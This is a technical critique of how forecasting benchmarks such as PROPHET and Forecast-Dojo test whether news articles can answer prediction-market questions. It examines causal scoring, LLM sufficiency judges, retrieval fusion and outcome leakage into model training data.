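PROPHET's score, Causal Intervened Likelihood (CIL), treats each news article as the report of one event that either happened or did not. Suppose the question is whether a regulator will block a merger, the regulator does block it, and one article reports that the regulator sued in March. Tao and colleagues estimate how likely a block would be if someone forced the lawsuit to happen and if someone prevented it. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the article scores $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. If the merger goes through instead, the score uses the probabilities of no block, so the same article scores $0.4 - 0.9 = -0.5$.

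Let $X_i$ be 1 if the event in article $i$ happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\hat{Y}$ be the true answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CIL}_i = P(Y=\hat{Y} \mid do(X_i=1)) - P(Y=\hat{Y} \mid do(X_i=0)).$$

CIL scores run from −1 to 1. CIL is an outcome-aware check because its formula contains the true answer, so nobody can calculate a score until the question has resolved. In the 2026 revision of PROPHET, a question counts as inferable if at least one of its articles scores above 0.7.

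### Forcing an event instead of observing it

The $do$ in the formula stands for an intervention, which sets whether an event happens regardless of what would otherwise have caused it. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* (2025) explains this as the difference between observing and doing. Two things can rise together without either affecting the other, as in Tao and colleagues' example of ice cream sales and drownings, which both go up in hot weather.

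The same thing can happen with news. In this invented example, an article reports that a senator has come out against the merger. A week earlier, the regulator's economists may have warned that the deal would raise prices. There is a 40% chance of such a warning. The senator opposes the deal 90% of the time after a warning and 20% of the time without one. The chance that the regulator blocks the merger depends on both events:

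| | Senator opposes the deal | Senator stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Economists issue a warning | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No warning | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The senator has little influence, since opposition adds only 0.1 to the chance of a block in either row. But news of the senator's opposition also raises the probability that the economists issued a warning, from 40% to 75%. The chance of a block after seeing the article is therefore $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$. If the senator stays silent, it is about 0.15, so observing the senator's position changes the forecast by 0.50.

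Forcing the senator to speak or stay silent would reveal nothing about the economists, so the chance of a warning stays at 40%:

$$P(\text{block} \mid do(\text{oppose})) = 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

$$P(\text{block} \mid do(\text{silent})) = 0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

If the regulator blocks the merger, the article's CIL is 0.10, a fifth of the difference that a reader would observe.

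The general version of this calculation is the adjustment formula:

$$P(Y=\hat{Y} \mid do(X_i=1)) = \sum_{n} P(Y=\hat{Y} \mid X_i=1, N_i=n)\,P(N_i=n).$$

Here $N_i$ stands for the events reported shortly before article $i$, and the sum runs over every combination of those events happening or not. The same formula with $X_i=0$ gives the other half of the score. We can't observe what would have happened without the lawsuit, so it helps that the right-hand side contains only ordinary conditional probabilities.

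To choose $N_i$, Tao and colleagues assume that a later event cannot cause an earlier one, and that an event can directly affect another only within a limited window (30 days in the revision). Older events can have an effect only through more recent ones. All the direct causes of an event therefore fall in the 30 days before it.

The time order is uncontroversial, but the window is open to dispute because a law passed in March can decide a court case in December even if nothing newsworthy happens in between. The formula also requires the articles to cover the direct causes of the event. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* states that researchers using the same formula must have measured every direct cause. If no article mentioned the economists' warning, the method could not adjust for it.

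A smaller problem is that PROPHET's window includes articles published on the same day as article $i$, so the events it holds fixed can include consequences of the event under study. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* notes that such consequences must not be held fixed. If the regulator sues in the morning and the target company's shares fall in the afternoon, treating the fall as a background condition can hide part of the lawsuit's effect.

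### From Polymarket to 612 questions

For the revision, Tao and colleagues started with the Polymarket questions that resolved in January 2025. A language model wrote three kinds of search query for each question, covering the people and organizations involved, the steps by which the question might resolve, and similar past events. The researchers ran these queries on Media Cloud, an open-source news database, and discarded articles dated after the question resolved.

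A language model then rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6. The researchers removed all articles rated 1 because they were irrelevant, and all articles rated 6 because an article with the wrong date might state the answer. However, the rating prompt defines 6 only as "most relevant", so a model following it could give a 6 to the best legitimate evidence, and the benchmark would lose it.

The kept questions still have about 560 articles each, with an average length of about 1,250 words. The adjustment formula takes a lot of computation at this scale because the number of combinations doubles with every earlier event, exceeding a million at twenty events. The researchers therefore compressed related news before calculating the scores. Compression also helps with repeated coverage. If ten articles report the same lawsuit, supposing that one is false and the other nine are true should hardly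 change the forecast, so each article would score close to zero.

QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, supplied the probabilities. Of 655 questions, 612 had at least one article above 0.7, and the researchers set the other 43 apart. The first version of the paper used a different procedure:

| | First version (2025) | Revision (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | GPT-4o-mini | QwQ-32B |
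| Window for direct causes | 3 days | 30 days |
| Articles per question | 100 | about 560 |
| Rule for keeping a question | Enough articles above a threshold, neither number given | One article above 0.7 |
| Questions kept | 99 of 152 (65%) | 612 of 655 (93%) |

The questions, the scoring model, the window, the number of articles and the rule all changed between the two versions, and the paper does not test these changes separately. The rise from 65% to 93% therefore does not necessarily mean that the new questions were easier to research. The revision's appendix still names the old model and the three-day window, apparently left over from the first version.

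Because the score depends on the true answer, an incorrect label reverses its sign. The revised paper introduces the task with a question about whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be at least $4 trillion on January 20, 2025. One figure gives the answer as Yes and another as No. The correct answer is No, since the market was worth $3.36 trillion that day (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026) and first passed $4 trillion in July 2025 (Weiss, 2025). If the mistake is only in the figure, it does no harm. If it is also in the data, every article that made a $4 trillion market less likely received a negative score when it should have received a positive one.

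### Did the kept questions benefit more from news?

To validate the method, Tao and colleagues gave models the highest-scoring articles for each question and compared their forecasts with forecasts made without articles. On the 0-to-1 scale, the Brier score changed by 0.0835 in the kept set and 0.0176 in the other set. They concluded that CIL separates questions that the news can support from those it cannot.

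The paper almost certainly reverses the subtraction in its definition of the change in Brier score. It defines the change as the score with articles minus the score without, so the positive change it reports would mean that the articles made forecasts worse. But in the first version, ten top-scored articles improved GPT-4o's Brier score from 25.42 to 16.03 on a scale multiplied by 100. That is a gain of 0.094 on the 0-to-1 scale, close to the 0.0835 in the revision. The first version also showed improvements as positive numbers.

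A more serious problem is that the statistical tests compare the changes with thresholds of 0.077 for the kept set and 0.027 for the other, and the paper gives no reason for either number. It would be more natural to test whether the articles helped at all, or whether they helped the kept set more than the other. The kept set's threshold is just below its observed change of 0.0835, and the other set's is just above its observed change of 0.0176. If the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing these results, passing the tests is very weak evidence.

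The smaller set also has only 43 questions. If the gain from articles varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the 95% margin of error on the average gain would be about 0.06. The true average could then be anything from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.08.

More questions would not remove the circularity in this comparison. Imagine a benchmark made up entirely of coin tosses. Each toss comes with one irrelevant article that convinces language models to forecast 90% heads, while its absence would lead them to forecast 10%. The article scores 0.8 when the coin lands heads and −0.8 when it lands tails, so PROPHET's rule keeps the heads and sets the tails apart. A model that reads the article gets these Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale:

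| Questions | Score without articles (forecast 50%) | Score with the article (forecast 90%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (heads) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Set apart (tails) | 0.25 | 0.81 | −0.56 |
| All | 0.25 | 0.41 | −0.16 |

The validation would look very successful even though no article contained any information and reading them made the average forecast worse. PROPHET's real articles are surely more useful than this, but its validation cannot show that they are. The test is circular in two ways, because the true answer determines both which questions the researchers keep and which articles the models read.

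The first version includes a comparison that has only the first of these problems. Tao and colleagues used two ordinary search methods, without access to the answer, to pick ten articles per question. "Simple search" chose the articles whose summaries were most similar to the question, and "rated search" chose the articles a language model rated most relevant. The table shows how much each method improved the Brier score, multiplied by 100.

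| Model | Search method | Gain in kept set | Gain in other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Simple | 4.20 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | Rated | 5.40 | −1.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simple | 2.73 | 1.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rated | 3.44 | −2.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Simple | 3.21 | −2.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Rated | 5.61 | −5.24 |

All six gains are larger in the kept set. This is better evidence for CIL than the revised test, because articles chosen without using the answer also helped more with the kept questions. The pattern also held for three models, none of which was used to divide the questions.

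However, the coin-toss example produces the same pattern, with gains in the kept set and losses in the other set. The articles' scores also suggest that the answers affected how the questions were divided. On average, the articles found by simple search scored close to zero in the kept set and about −0.046 in the other set. If the questions in the other set only lacked evidence, their articles should not have leaned consistently toward the wrong answer. Some of those questions were probably upsets, where reasonable evidence pointed to an outcome that didn't happen, rather than questions that nobody could research.

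### The best of 560 scores

A threshold of 0.7 is high for a single article, because the event it reports must raise the probability of the true answer from below 0.3 to above 0.7. The average positive score in the kept set is only 0.20. But a question needs only one article that meets the threshold, and each question has about 560 candidates.

As an illustration, suppose none of a question's articles is useful, but the scoring model makes occasional mistakes that push 0.5% of them above 0.7. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one article passes is

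$$1 - 0.995^{560} \approx 0.94.$$

So 94% of completely unanswerable questions would pass, compared with the 93% of real questions that did. This similarity does not show that PROPHET's questions are unanswerable, because nobody has measured the scoring model's error rate. It does show that a high pass rate is weak evidence that the questions are answerable. The result also depends heavily on the number of articles:

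| Share of useless articles scored above 0.7 by mistake | Questions passing with 100 articles | Questions passing with 560 articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 43% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 94% |
| 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |

In practice, mistakes are not independent. Articles on the same question repeat each other, and a model that misreads one will probably misread others like it. If the 560 articles behaved like 56 independent ones, only 24% of useless questions would pass at an error rate of 0.5%. Compressing related news may have a similar effect, depending on how many separate events remain. Requiring several high scores would also help, but with 560 independent articles and the same error rate, 77% of useless questions would still have at least two articles above 0.7, and 53% would have at least three.

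The average score in the kept set is −0.013, slightly against the true answer, so the questions passed because of exceptional articles rather than the news as a whole. A negative average does not mean that the news was misleading, because CIL usually gives a negative score to sound evidence for an outcome that remains unlikely. For example, if a lawsuit correctly raises the estimated chance that a merger will be blocked from 10% to 30%, the merger will still go through seven times out of ten, and each time the article about the lawsuit will score −0.2.

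Tao and colleagues could check the threshold with the scores they already have. Reversing a question's answer changes the sign of every score, so a question would also pass with the wrong answer if any of its articles scored below −0.7. This could be common, because negative scores are larger in magnitude on average than positive ones (−0.25 compared with 0.20). If most of the 612 questions passed with either answer, the test would mainly be detecting that some articles strongly affect the scoring model. They could also score each question using articles collected for an unrelated question, to estimate directly how often questions pass with useless articles.

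### A cause is not the same as evidence

CIL measures how much an event changes the outcome, but a forecaster needs to know how much a report of the event should change a prediction. Even a perfectly calculated CIL would therefore not measure answerability as a forecaster needs it. In the merger example, the senator's opposition has an effect of 0.10, but reading about it should change the prediction by 0.50. In an extreme case, a poll showing a candidate ten points ahead may be the best evidence available, yet its true CIL is close to zero because the poll has little effect on the result.

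An event can also have a large effect without giving the forecaster any new information. Suppose 90% of senators who run for reelection win, and the question is whether a particular senator, already known to be running, will win. An article reports that the senator entered the race. The senator could not win without entering, so the article scores 0.9 if the senator wins. The question passes easily, but the article gives the forecaster no reason to move from the base rate of 90%.

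The 0.7 threshold is also closer to a test for confident forecasts than for useful evidence, because an article can score above it only if its event makes the true answer more than 70% likely. The contested merger in the first section is answerable because the evidence raises the forecast from 10% to 50%. But an article about the lawsuit that raises the chance of a block to 50% can score at most 0.5, so it would fail.

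A question may also fail when the articles settle it only in combination. Suppose a central bank will raise its rate if at least three of its five committee members vote for a rise. Two have said they will vote against it. The other three each had an independent 50% chance of promising to vote for it, and all three did, each in a separate article. Together, the three promises make the rise certain. But the formula scores each promise by averaging over whether the other two happened. If one member promises, there is a 25% chance that the other two also promise and the rate goes up. If that member doesn't promise, there is no chance. Each article therefore scores 0.25, and the question fails.

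CIL may work better as a check of answerability when unobserved causes make it fail as a causal estimate. If no article covers the economists' warning, the scoring model can use only the fact that the senator's opposition often comes before a block, and the article scores about 0.50 instead of 0.10. That score is five times too high as an estimate of the senator's influence, but it correctly measures what a reader can learn from the article. The same applies to the poll, because voters' private intentions are not in the news collection.

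Tao and colleagues respond to doubts about their assumptions that they are not trying to model every cause of an event. They want common-sense rules that capture the main patterns in the news well enough for this task. That is a reasonable defense of CIL as a rough score, but it means that the causal formula does not guarantee the result, so the method has to be judged by its validation.

### Where the probabilities come from

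The adjustment formula needs the probability of the true answer under many combinations of events, almost none of which occurred. Tao and colleagues get these probabilities by asking a language model. Their prompt lists background events that happened and background events that didn't, then introduces the event being scored with the words "Most importantly". The model must give at least three reasons for No and three for Yes, rate the strength of each, and output a probability. They use a separate prompt to ask how likely each combination of background events is.

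The words "Most importantly" tell the model to give extra weight to the event it is supposed to test. This probably exaggerates both positive and negative effects, making it easier for an article to pass 0.7.

It is also often unclear what it would mean for the events in an article not to have happened. In one example from the first version, the question is whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention will rate the risk from mpox above "Very Low". A high-scoring article reports that only 23% of people at risk were fully vaccinated. If that "didn't happen", the true figure could have been 5% or 80%, which would have opposite implications for the risk. The model has to choose an alternative, and a different choice could give a very different score. Many articles also report several events, and the prompt does not specify which one to remove.

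Another example in the paper is the question of whether Tim Walz will win the 2024 vice-presidential debate. The high-scoring article reports that J. D. Vance gave a polished performance while Walz struggled. This is strong evidence, but the article describes the debate, so someone forecasting beforehand could not have read it. A score that rewards large effects will favor articles written when the outcome is almost known.

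Tao and colleagues cite Bynum and Cho's *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) to explain why a language model cannot provide the interventional probabilities directly. That paper uses language models to generate artificial data that follow a causal structure chosen by the user. In one example, GPT-2 generates data in which a decision to go to the gym affects the weather. Bynum and Cho can use any structure because they only need data with a known structure for testing statistical methods, but PROPHET needs the model's probabilities to be accurate about the world.

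Bynum and Cho also point out that everything a language model generates has a common cause, the text it was trained on. For PROPHET, this means that a single error learned from that text can affect the scores of all the articles for a question. If the model greatly underestimates how often regulators block mergers without a lawsuit, every article about a lawsuit will get an inflated score.

In pilot experiments, different language models gave slightly different scores. Tao and colleagues therefore asked a single model several times. In the first version, they averaged two answers for each probability. They say their later results with other models support the same conclusions. Averaging reduces random variation but does not correct a mistake the model makes every time. Models trained on similar text may also misread the same articles in the same way, so agreement between them is weaker evidence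 than it seems.

The scoring model's training data might also have included the outcomes. Qwen's *QwQ-32B* (2025) dates the model to March 2025, after all the questions had resolved. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, lists the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024 in *QwQ 32B* (2025). If that date is right, the training data is unlikely to cover events from January 2025, but the date does not come from the developer.

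A model's memory of the outcome could make a question look either less or more answerable than it is. A model that clearly remembered the outcome would give the true answer a high probability whether or not the event in the article happened. The difference between the two probabilities would be close to zero, so the question would fail. A vague memory could make the question look more answerable. If the report of a lawsuit leads the model to recall that the merger collapsed, but the instruction to imagine no lawsuit does not, the article gets a high score for evidence it doesn't contain.

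The risk is clearer for some of the models that Tao and colleagues tested. Claude 4 Sonnet's training data runs to March 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* page lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 for that model, the same month the questions resolved. A model trained on some of the outcomes will do well without articles, so the articles have less room to improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn that results of this kind are hard to trust because information about outcomes can reach a model in many ways.

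### What forecasters gained from the articles

In the revision, Tao and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval often failed to improve forecasts, and that search agents, which look for information over several steps, had mixed results. Yet if 93% of the revision's questions have strong supporting evidence, giving a model relevant news should usually improve its forecasts. In the first version, both search methods improved forecasts in the kept set for all three models.

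The researchers see such gaps as room for better retrieval, since a search that picks ten articles out of 560 can easily miss the one that matters. But the results would look the same if many questions had passed because of a scoring error and had no valuable article to find, or if the models already knew some of the outcomes.

Tao and colleagues also use the top-scored articles to estimate how well a perfect search would do. They acknowledge that this is not a real forecasting method, because it depends on the answer, and present it only as a bound on performance. These results from the first version are for the kept set, with ten articles per question and the Brier score multiplied by 100:

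| Model | Articles from simple search | Top-scored articles |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 24.19 | 13.72 |
| GPT-4o | 21.22 | 16.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.18 | 17.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.64 | 24.86 |

This bound is probably too optimistic. A perfect search would find the most informative articles, including those that point to an outcome that doesn't happen. Selecting articles by CIL leaves those out, so the model sees only articles that point to the correct outcome. In the first version, top-scored articles from the first 20% of a question's history produced better forecasts than ordinary retrieval from the whole of it. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that good early forecasts are possible. But among dozens of early articles pointing in different directions, some will turn out to be right, even if nobody could have known which ones at the time.

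The choice of articles also affects which models look best. o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did worse than GPT-4o when given articles from simple search but better when given the top-scored ones. Tao and colleagues conclude that forecasting relies heavily on long reasoning. o1-mini may instead have been more willing to follow the articles it received, which improves accuracy when they were chosen to support the correct answer.

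A comparison of two prompts fits this explanation. One required models to give reasons for both Yes and No, while the other only told them to think step by step. All four models tested with both prompts did better with the two-sided prompt when given ten articles from simple search, but better with the step-by-step prompt when given ten top-scored articles. Tao and colleagues suggest that the two-sided prompt restrains a model, which helps when useful information is scarce and hurts when it is plentiful. But the top-scored articles were also one-sided, so looking for reasons to doubt them could only hurt a model's score. The same habit would protect a forecaster who doesn't know which articles are right.

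## Can a language model judge whether the evidence is sufficient?

Another way to check a question is to show a language model the articles and ask whether they contain enough to answer it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues developed this check in *Sufficient Context* (2024) for factual questions that a model answers using retrieved documents. They wanted to know whether wrong answers came from misreading the documents or from documents that lacked the answer.

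They call the documents supplied with a question its context. The context is sufficient if it contains everything needed for "a definitive answer", and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, a document saying that Ali lives in Paris does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If another document mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

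The judge doesn't need the true answer, because the definition requires only that the documents support some answer, even a wrong one. If the only document about a politician gives the wrong birthplace, the context is still sufficient for a question asking where the politician was born. The judge can therefore check a forecasting question without using the outcome, which avoids the circularity in PROPHET's score. The check can also keep a question like the one about *Moana*, where most of the evidence pointed the wrong way.

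*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of questions about Mexican financial regulation, records whether the documents support the essential facts in the correct answer fully, partly or not at all. A forecasting benchmark that used this method would tend to exclude questions with surprising outcomes, because little of the earlier news supports those outcomes.

Joren and colleagues tested several judges on 115 examples that people had labeled without seeing the true answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human label on 93.0% of them when its instructions included one worked example, and on 87.0% without it. Searching the documents for the wording of the correct answer matched the human label on 80.9%. With only 115 examples, the margin of error on the best result is about 5 points.

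They then used the judge to sort questions from three larger benchmarks. Leading models still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose context the judge rated insufficient. In some cases, the model could answer without the documents or supply the one fact they left out. In others, the question had only two possible answers and the model guessed correctly, or the judge's rating was wrong. On the 115 human-labeled examples, models answered only 8–23% correctly when the context was insufficient, but those questions were chosen to depend on the documents.

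A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the context was sufficient. It is even weaker in forecasting, where many questions have only two possible answers, so a forecaster with no evidence will often pick the right one.

### Why a forecast cannot require a definitive answer

Joren and colleagues' definition needs changing before it can apply to forecasts. As it stands, the context in the Bank of Korea example would count as insufficient because the articles were informative but inconclusive. Only questions with a settled or nearly certain answer would count as having sufficient context.

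The formal version of the definition is looser, requiring only that some answer be plausible given the context. Taken literally, it would count the context as sufficient for every yes-or-no question, even one about a coin toss, because Yes and No are both plausible. Joren and colleagues fix this for factual questions by also requiring that a context with several plausible answers show which one applies. For a forecast, that again means requiring near-certainty.

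A score has the same problem as a yes-or-no verdict if the top of the scale still means certainty. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to rate evidence about a scientific claim from 0 to 1. Decisive evidence for or against the claim gets a 1, and irrelevant papers get a 0. Partly relevant papers and credible papers that disagree both get scores in between. On this scale, strong but conflicting evidence that raises the chance of a merger being blocked from 10% to 50% could get the same score as one loosely related article.

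A judge of answerability would also need to estimate the base rate, and a rating of how conclusive the evidence is leaves that out.

### One article or the whole record

*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from legal scholarship. A single item of evidence is relevant if it has some bearing on a disputed fact, while the evidence as a whole is sufficient if it could support a finding.

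The paper is about AI assistants that search records of past conversations. In one case, a user asks how many days a camera accessory took to arrive. One record gives the order date, February 5, and another gives the arrival date, February 10. Each record is relevant, but the assistant needs both to answer the question.

How often a search method finds relevant records is also a poor guide to how often it finds sufficient ones. On one benchmark, a method based on the memory system A-Mem found at least one record containing part of the answer for 82.2% of questions, but models judged its results sufficient only 38.0% of the time. A method based on another system, Mem0, found such a record less often (64.8%), but models judged its results sufficient more often (48.0%).

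A judge that reads all the articles together, rather than one at a time as in PROPHET's test, could detect that three committee members' promises to vote for a rate rise make a majority. It could also allow for ten reports of the same lawsuit being hardly more informative than one.

### How Forecast-Dojo checks its evidence

Ye and colleagues adapted the sufficient-context check for Forecast-Dojo and applied it to Polymarket events that had already passed filters for trading activity and uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 8 to 14 search queries for each event. About half were for evidence on the event itself, such as polls, official statements and leading indicators. The rest were for background, including how similar events had turned out.

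The instructions include sample queries, such as "Jerome Powell Jackson Hole 2025 speech" and "Fed rate cut history 2024 pause cycle", for the question of whether the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in September 2025. They forbid searches for the result.

Ye and colleagues then ran every query through two search methods. BM25 ranks articles by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. The other compares numerical representations of meaning, so it can find an article that makes the same point in different words. Each method returned its top ten articles dated at least two days before the market closed. Ye and colleagues left this gap because news from the final day may reveal the result and because time zones make dates imprecise.

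With 14 queries and two search methods, there are 28 ranked lists to combine. Ye and colleagues merged them by reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only an article's position in each list. If article $d$ has rank $r_l(d)$ in list $l$, its total score is

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{60 + r_l(d)},$$

where the sum covers only the lists that contain the article. In this invented example, three articles about a merger compete for a place:

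| Article | Position in the lists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General profile of the merger | 10th in three lists | 3/70 = 0.043 |
| Report on a court hearing | 5th in one list, 8th in another | 1/65 + 1/68 = 0.030 |
| Leaked letter from the regulator | 1st in one list | 1/61 = 0.016 |

The profile comes out ahead even though it never ranked above tenth, and the letter comes last despite ranking first in one search. Rank matters very little because the constant is 60, so first place scores 0.0164 and tenth place 0.0143. An article that appears in two lists always outscores one that appears in a single list.

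This favors articles that match many queries, which protects against one odd search result. But it can also push out an article that answers only one specific query, which may be the most useful one. The judge sees only the 15 highest-scoring articles. Forecasters in the benchmark can search much more, with up to 400 tool calls per forecast, so they might find articles the judge never saw.

Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether a competent forecaster could form a calibrated belief from those 15 articles alone. It rated them from 0 to 3 according to how far they would move someone who started at 50%:

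| Score | Movement from 50% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Insufficient |
| 1 | Small | Partial |
| 2 | Moderate | Sufficient |
| 3 | Large, because the articles essentially answer the question | Sufficient |

The instructions also include a rule about how recent the evidence must be. For a question about the number of posts someone will publish in a particular week, the verdict must be "insufficient" unless there is news from roughly the last two weeks, however many older articles mention the person. Older articles are acceptable for a one-off event whose preconditions last, such as a product announcement. This rule is useful because a search for a famous person will nearly always return something, even if none of it helps with the question.

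Ye and colleagues kept an event only if the judge rated its evidence sufficient and found no article that gave away the outcome:

| | Training events | Evaluation events |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence check | 1,777 | 378 |
| After the evidence check | 1,338 | 230 |
| Removed | 439 (25%) | 148 (39%) |

The removed events include both those with poor evidence and those with leaked outcomes, so 25% and 39% are upper limits on the share that failed for lack of evidence. Ye and colleagues do not separate partial verdicts from insufficient ones. A partial verdict means the articles contain some useful signal, so many of those events may have been answerable. The difference between 25% and 39% is too large to be chance, and Ye and colleagues do not explain it.

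### Confidence, and the wrong starting point

The judge's instructions define "sufficient" in two ways that do not quite agree. The written definition requires evidence that leads a forecaster to a confident belief, with a probability closer to 0 or 1, but the numerical scale requires only a moderate change in the probability. Articles that move a forecast from 50% to 70% could therefore be "partial" under the written definition and "sufficient" under the scale. Because the judge must choose the lower verdict when in doubt, the check may remove informative questions whose outcomes are still uncertain.

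Measuring movement from 50% causes a more basic problem. The table adds a rare event to the merger and the rate decision from the first section, with the gain again on the 0-to-1 Brier scale:

| Question | Base rate | Best probability from the record | Movement from 50% | Gain over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested merger | 10% | 50% | None | 0.16 |
| Rare event, no specific news | 5% | 5% | 45 points | 0 |
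| Well-signalled rate decision | 50% | 97% | 47 points | 0.22 |

Taken literally, the scale would reject the merger question despite its valuable evidence, and would keep the rare-event question even though the record supports nothing better than the base rate. The second mistake is a real risk because about half the queries look for background such as past outcomes. Articles about a long history of failed attempts could move a forecaster from 50% to 5% even if they contain nothing about the current attempt.

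The instructions partly guard against this by treating background as weaker than evidence of how the event is likely to turn out. But a long record of failure also indicates how the next attempt is likely to turn out. Claude Opus 4.6 may apply the scale more sensibly than the scale's wording suggests.

A starting point of 50% also makes little sense when there are more than two possible outcomes, as in 190 of the 230 evaluation events. If eight candidates are running, someone with no information would give each of them 12.5%. Evidence that raises one candidate's probability to 50% is then very informative, but the instructions do not cover how to rate it.

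The judge may have applied a low standard of confidence. In the last third of the events' lifetimes, the models' average Brier score was still 0.606 on the 0-to-2 scale. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 90% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question expects to score 0.18. Either the evidence was often less conclusive than the wording requires, or the models failed to find it or use it well.

A better prompt would ask the judge for a base rate from background information alone, then for a probability after reading the news about the event. The difference between the two would directly estimate how much the news adds. This estimate would still depend on which similar events the judge chose, but that choice would be visible.

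### One verdict for several forecast dates

The judge assessed each event only once, using articles dated up to two days before the close. Forecast-Dojo requires at least three forecasts per event, and most of them come earlier. The 230 evaluation events have 797 forecast dates in total, so at most 29% of the forecasts were made on the date the judge assessed.

An event with 30 eligible days, for example, gets five forecast dates, one from each six-day stretch. The earliest is at least 24 days before the date of the evidence check. If a regulator sues on day 20 to block a merger, an article about the lawsuit can make the evidence sufficient by day 30, but this doesn't show what a forecaster could have known on day 5.

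A final verdict that the evidence is insufficient is more likely to hold for earlier dates too, because the final record includes everything published before it. But an early report might raise the chance of a block from its base rate of 10% up to 40%, and a later one might bring it back down to 10%. The final forecast would then equal the base rate, even though the evidence supported a higher forecast between the two reports.

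Repeating the check on every forecast date would avoid the problem and let researchers drop individual dates without losing the whole event. For the events that Ye and colleagues kept, this would take 6,122 verdicts across training and evaluation, about four times the current 1,568.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, reuse the 230 evaluation events to test a forecaster that they trained on several dates per event. They distinguish three probabilities for each date: the best forecast from all the dated news, the best forecast from the articles the model found, and the forecast it gave. On average, the model's loss relative to an ideal forecaster is the sum of the loss from articles it missed and the loss from misjudging the articles it found.

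The judge's verdict likewise concerns only the 15 articles it received, so a verdict of "insufficient" could mean that the archive has nothing useful or that the search missed it. Neither part of the loss measures answerability. Both parts are zero for a model that assigns 50% to heads in a coin toss, although no evidence could have improved its forecast.

### What the judge already knows

Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the evidence, and Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the queries, were also among the 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested. This could favor both models, because events are more likely to stay in the benchmark if Opus 4.8's style of searching finds useful articles and Opus 4.6 judges them sufficient. However, when the models could search, three OpenAI models had better Brier scores than both of them, which makes a large advantage unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Repeating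 the check with another company's model would show how many verdicts depend on the judge.

A model whose training data included the outcome may also overestimate how strongly an early hint pointed to it, just as a human annotator who remembers the news might.

This risk appears small for the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, because its stated training cutoff is May 2025 and the earliest events began in June. It is a greater concern for the query writer, Claude Opus 4.8, because its stated cutoff is January 2026 and the training events run from June 2025 to February 2026. Its queries could have targeted developments that its training data showed to be decisive, without asking for the result. It had no such advantage on the evaluation events, which all came after its cutoff. This might help explain why more of the training events passed, but the two groups also differ in other ways. For example, 83%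 of the final evaluation events have more than two outcomes, compared with 55% of the training events.

Ye and colleagues instructed the judge to ignore anything it remembered about the outcome. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested how well such instructions work. They gave three models short texts about people with the names of 995 well-known public figures. The models had to label each person's occupation, age and country from the text alone, or answer that they could not tell.

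When a text contradicted what the models had learned about a famous person in training, all three followed the text. When the text gave no information about occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna still supplied the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time. For instance, it labeled Sheryl Crow an entertainer after reading only that she liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did this for occupation, age or country.

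A warning that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate to 25.7%. Replacing the names with a placeholder reduced it to zero, as did a reminder that the person in the text was not the famous one.

These results suggest that a judge's memory is most likely to interfere when the articles contain little information, which is when a benchmark needs a verdict based only on the articles. Comparing the labels with the facts would not have revealed the problem, because 98.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels were true of the famous person. Similarly, a judge that remembered outcomes could look very accurate when checked against what happened.

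However, Wang and Song tested facts about people rather than the outcomes of events, and they did not test Claude Opus 4.6. Their remedy is also harder to apply to forecasting, because a question about who will win the US presidential election in November 2024 is easy to recognize even without the candidates' names.

### How accurate are the verdicts?

Forecast-Dojo's judge also records which outcome the articles clearly favor, if any. According to the instructions, this is for checking later whether forecasts are well calibrated when the judge finds the evidence sufficient. Ye and colleagues report neither this comparison nor human labels for the verdicts. The 93% agreement that Joren and colleagues found was for a different model, a different prompt and factual questions, so it doesn't establish how accurate this judge is.

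A comparison with outcomes would have to include the events that the judge rejected. Suppose the favored outcome was right for 80% of the events the judge kept. That would mean little if the favored outcome was also right for 80% of the rejected events, or if most events of that kind end the same way. It would be more useful to find that forecasts based on the articles beat the base rate by a clear margin for the kept events but not for the rejected ones.

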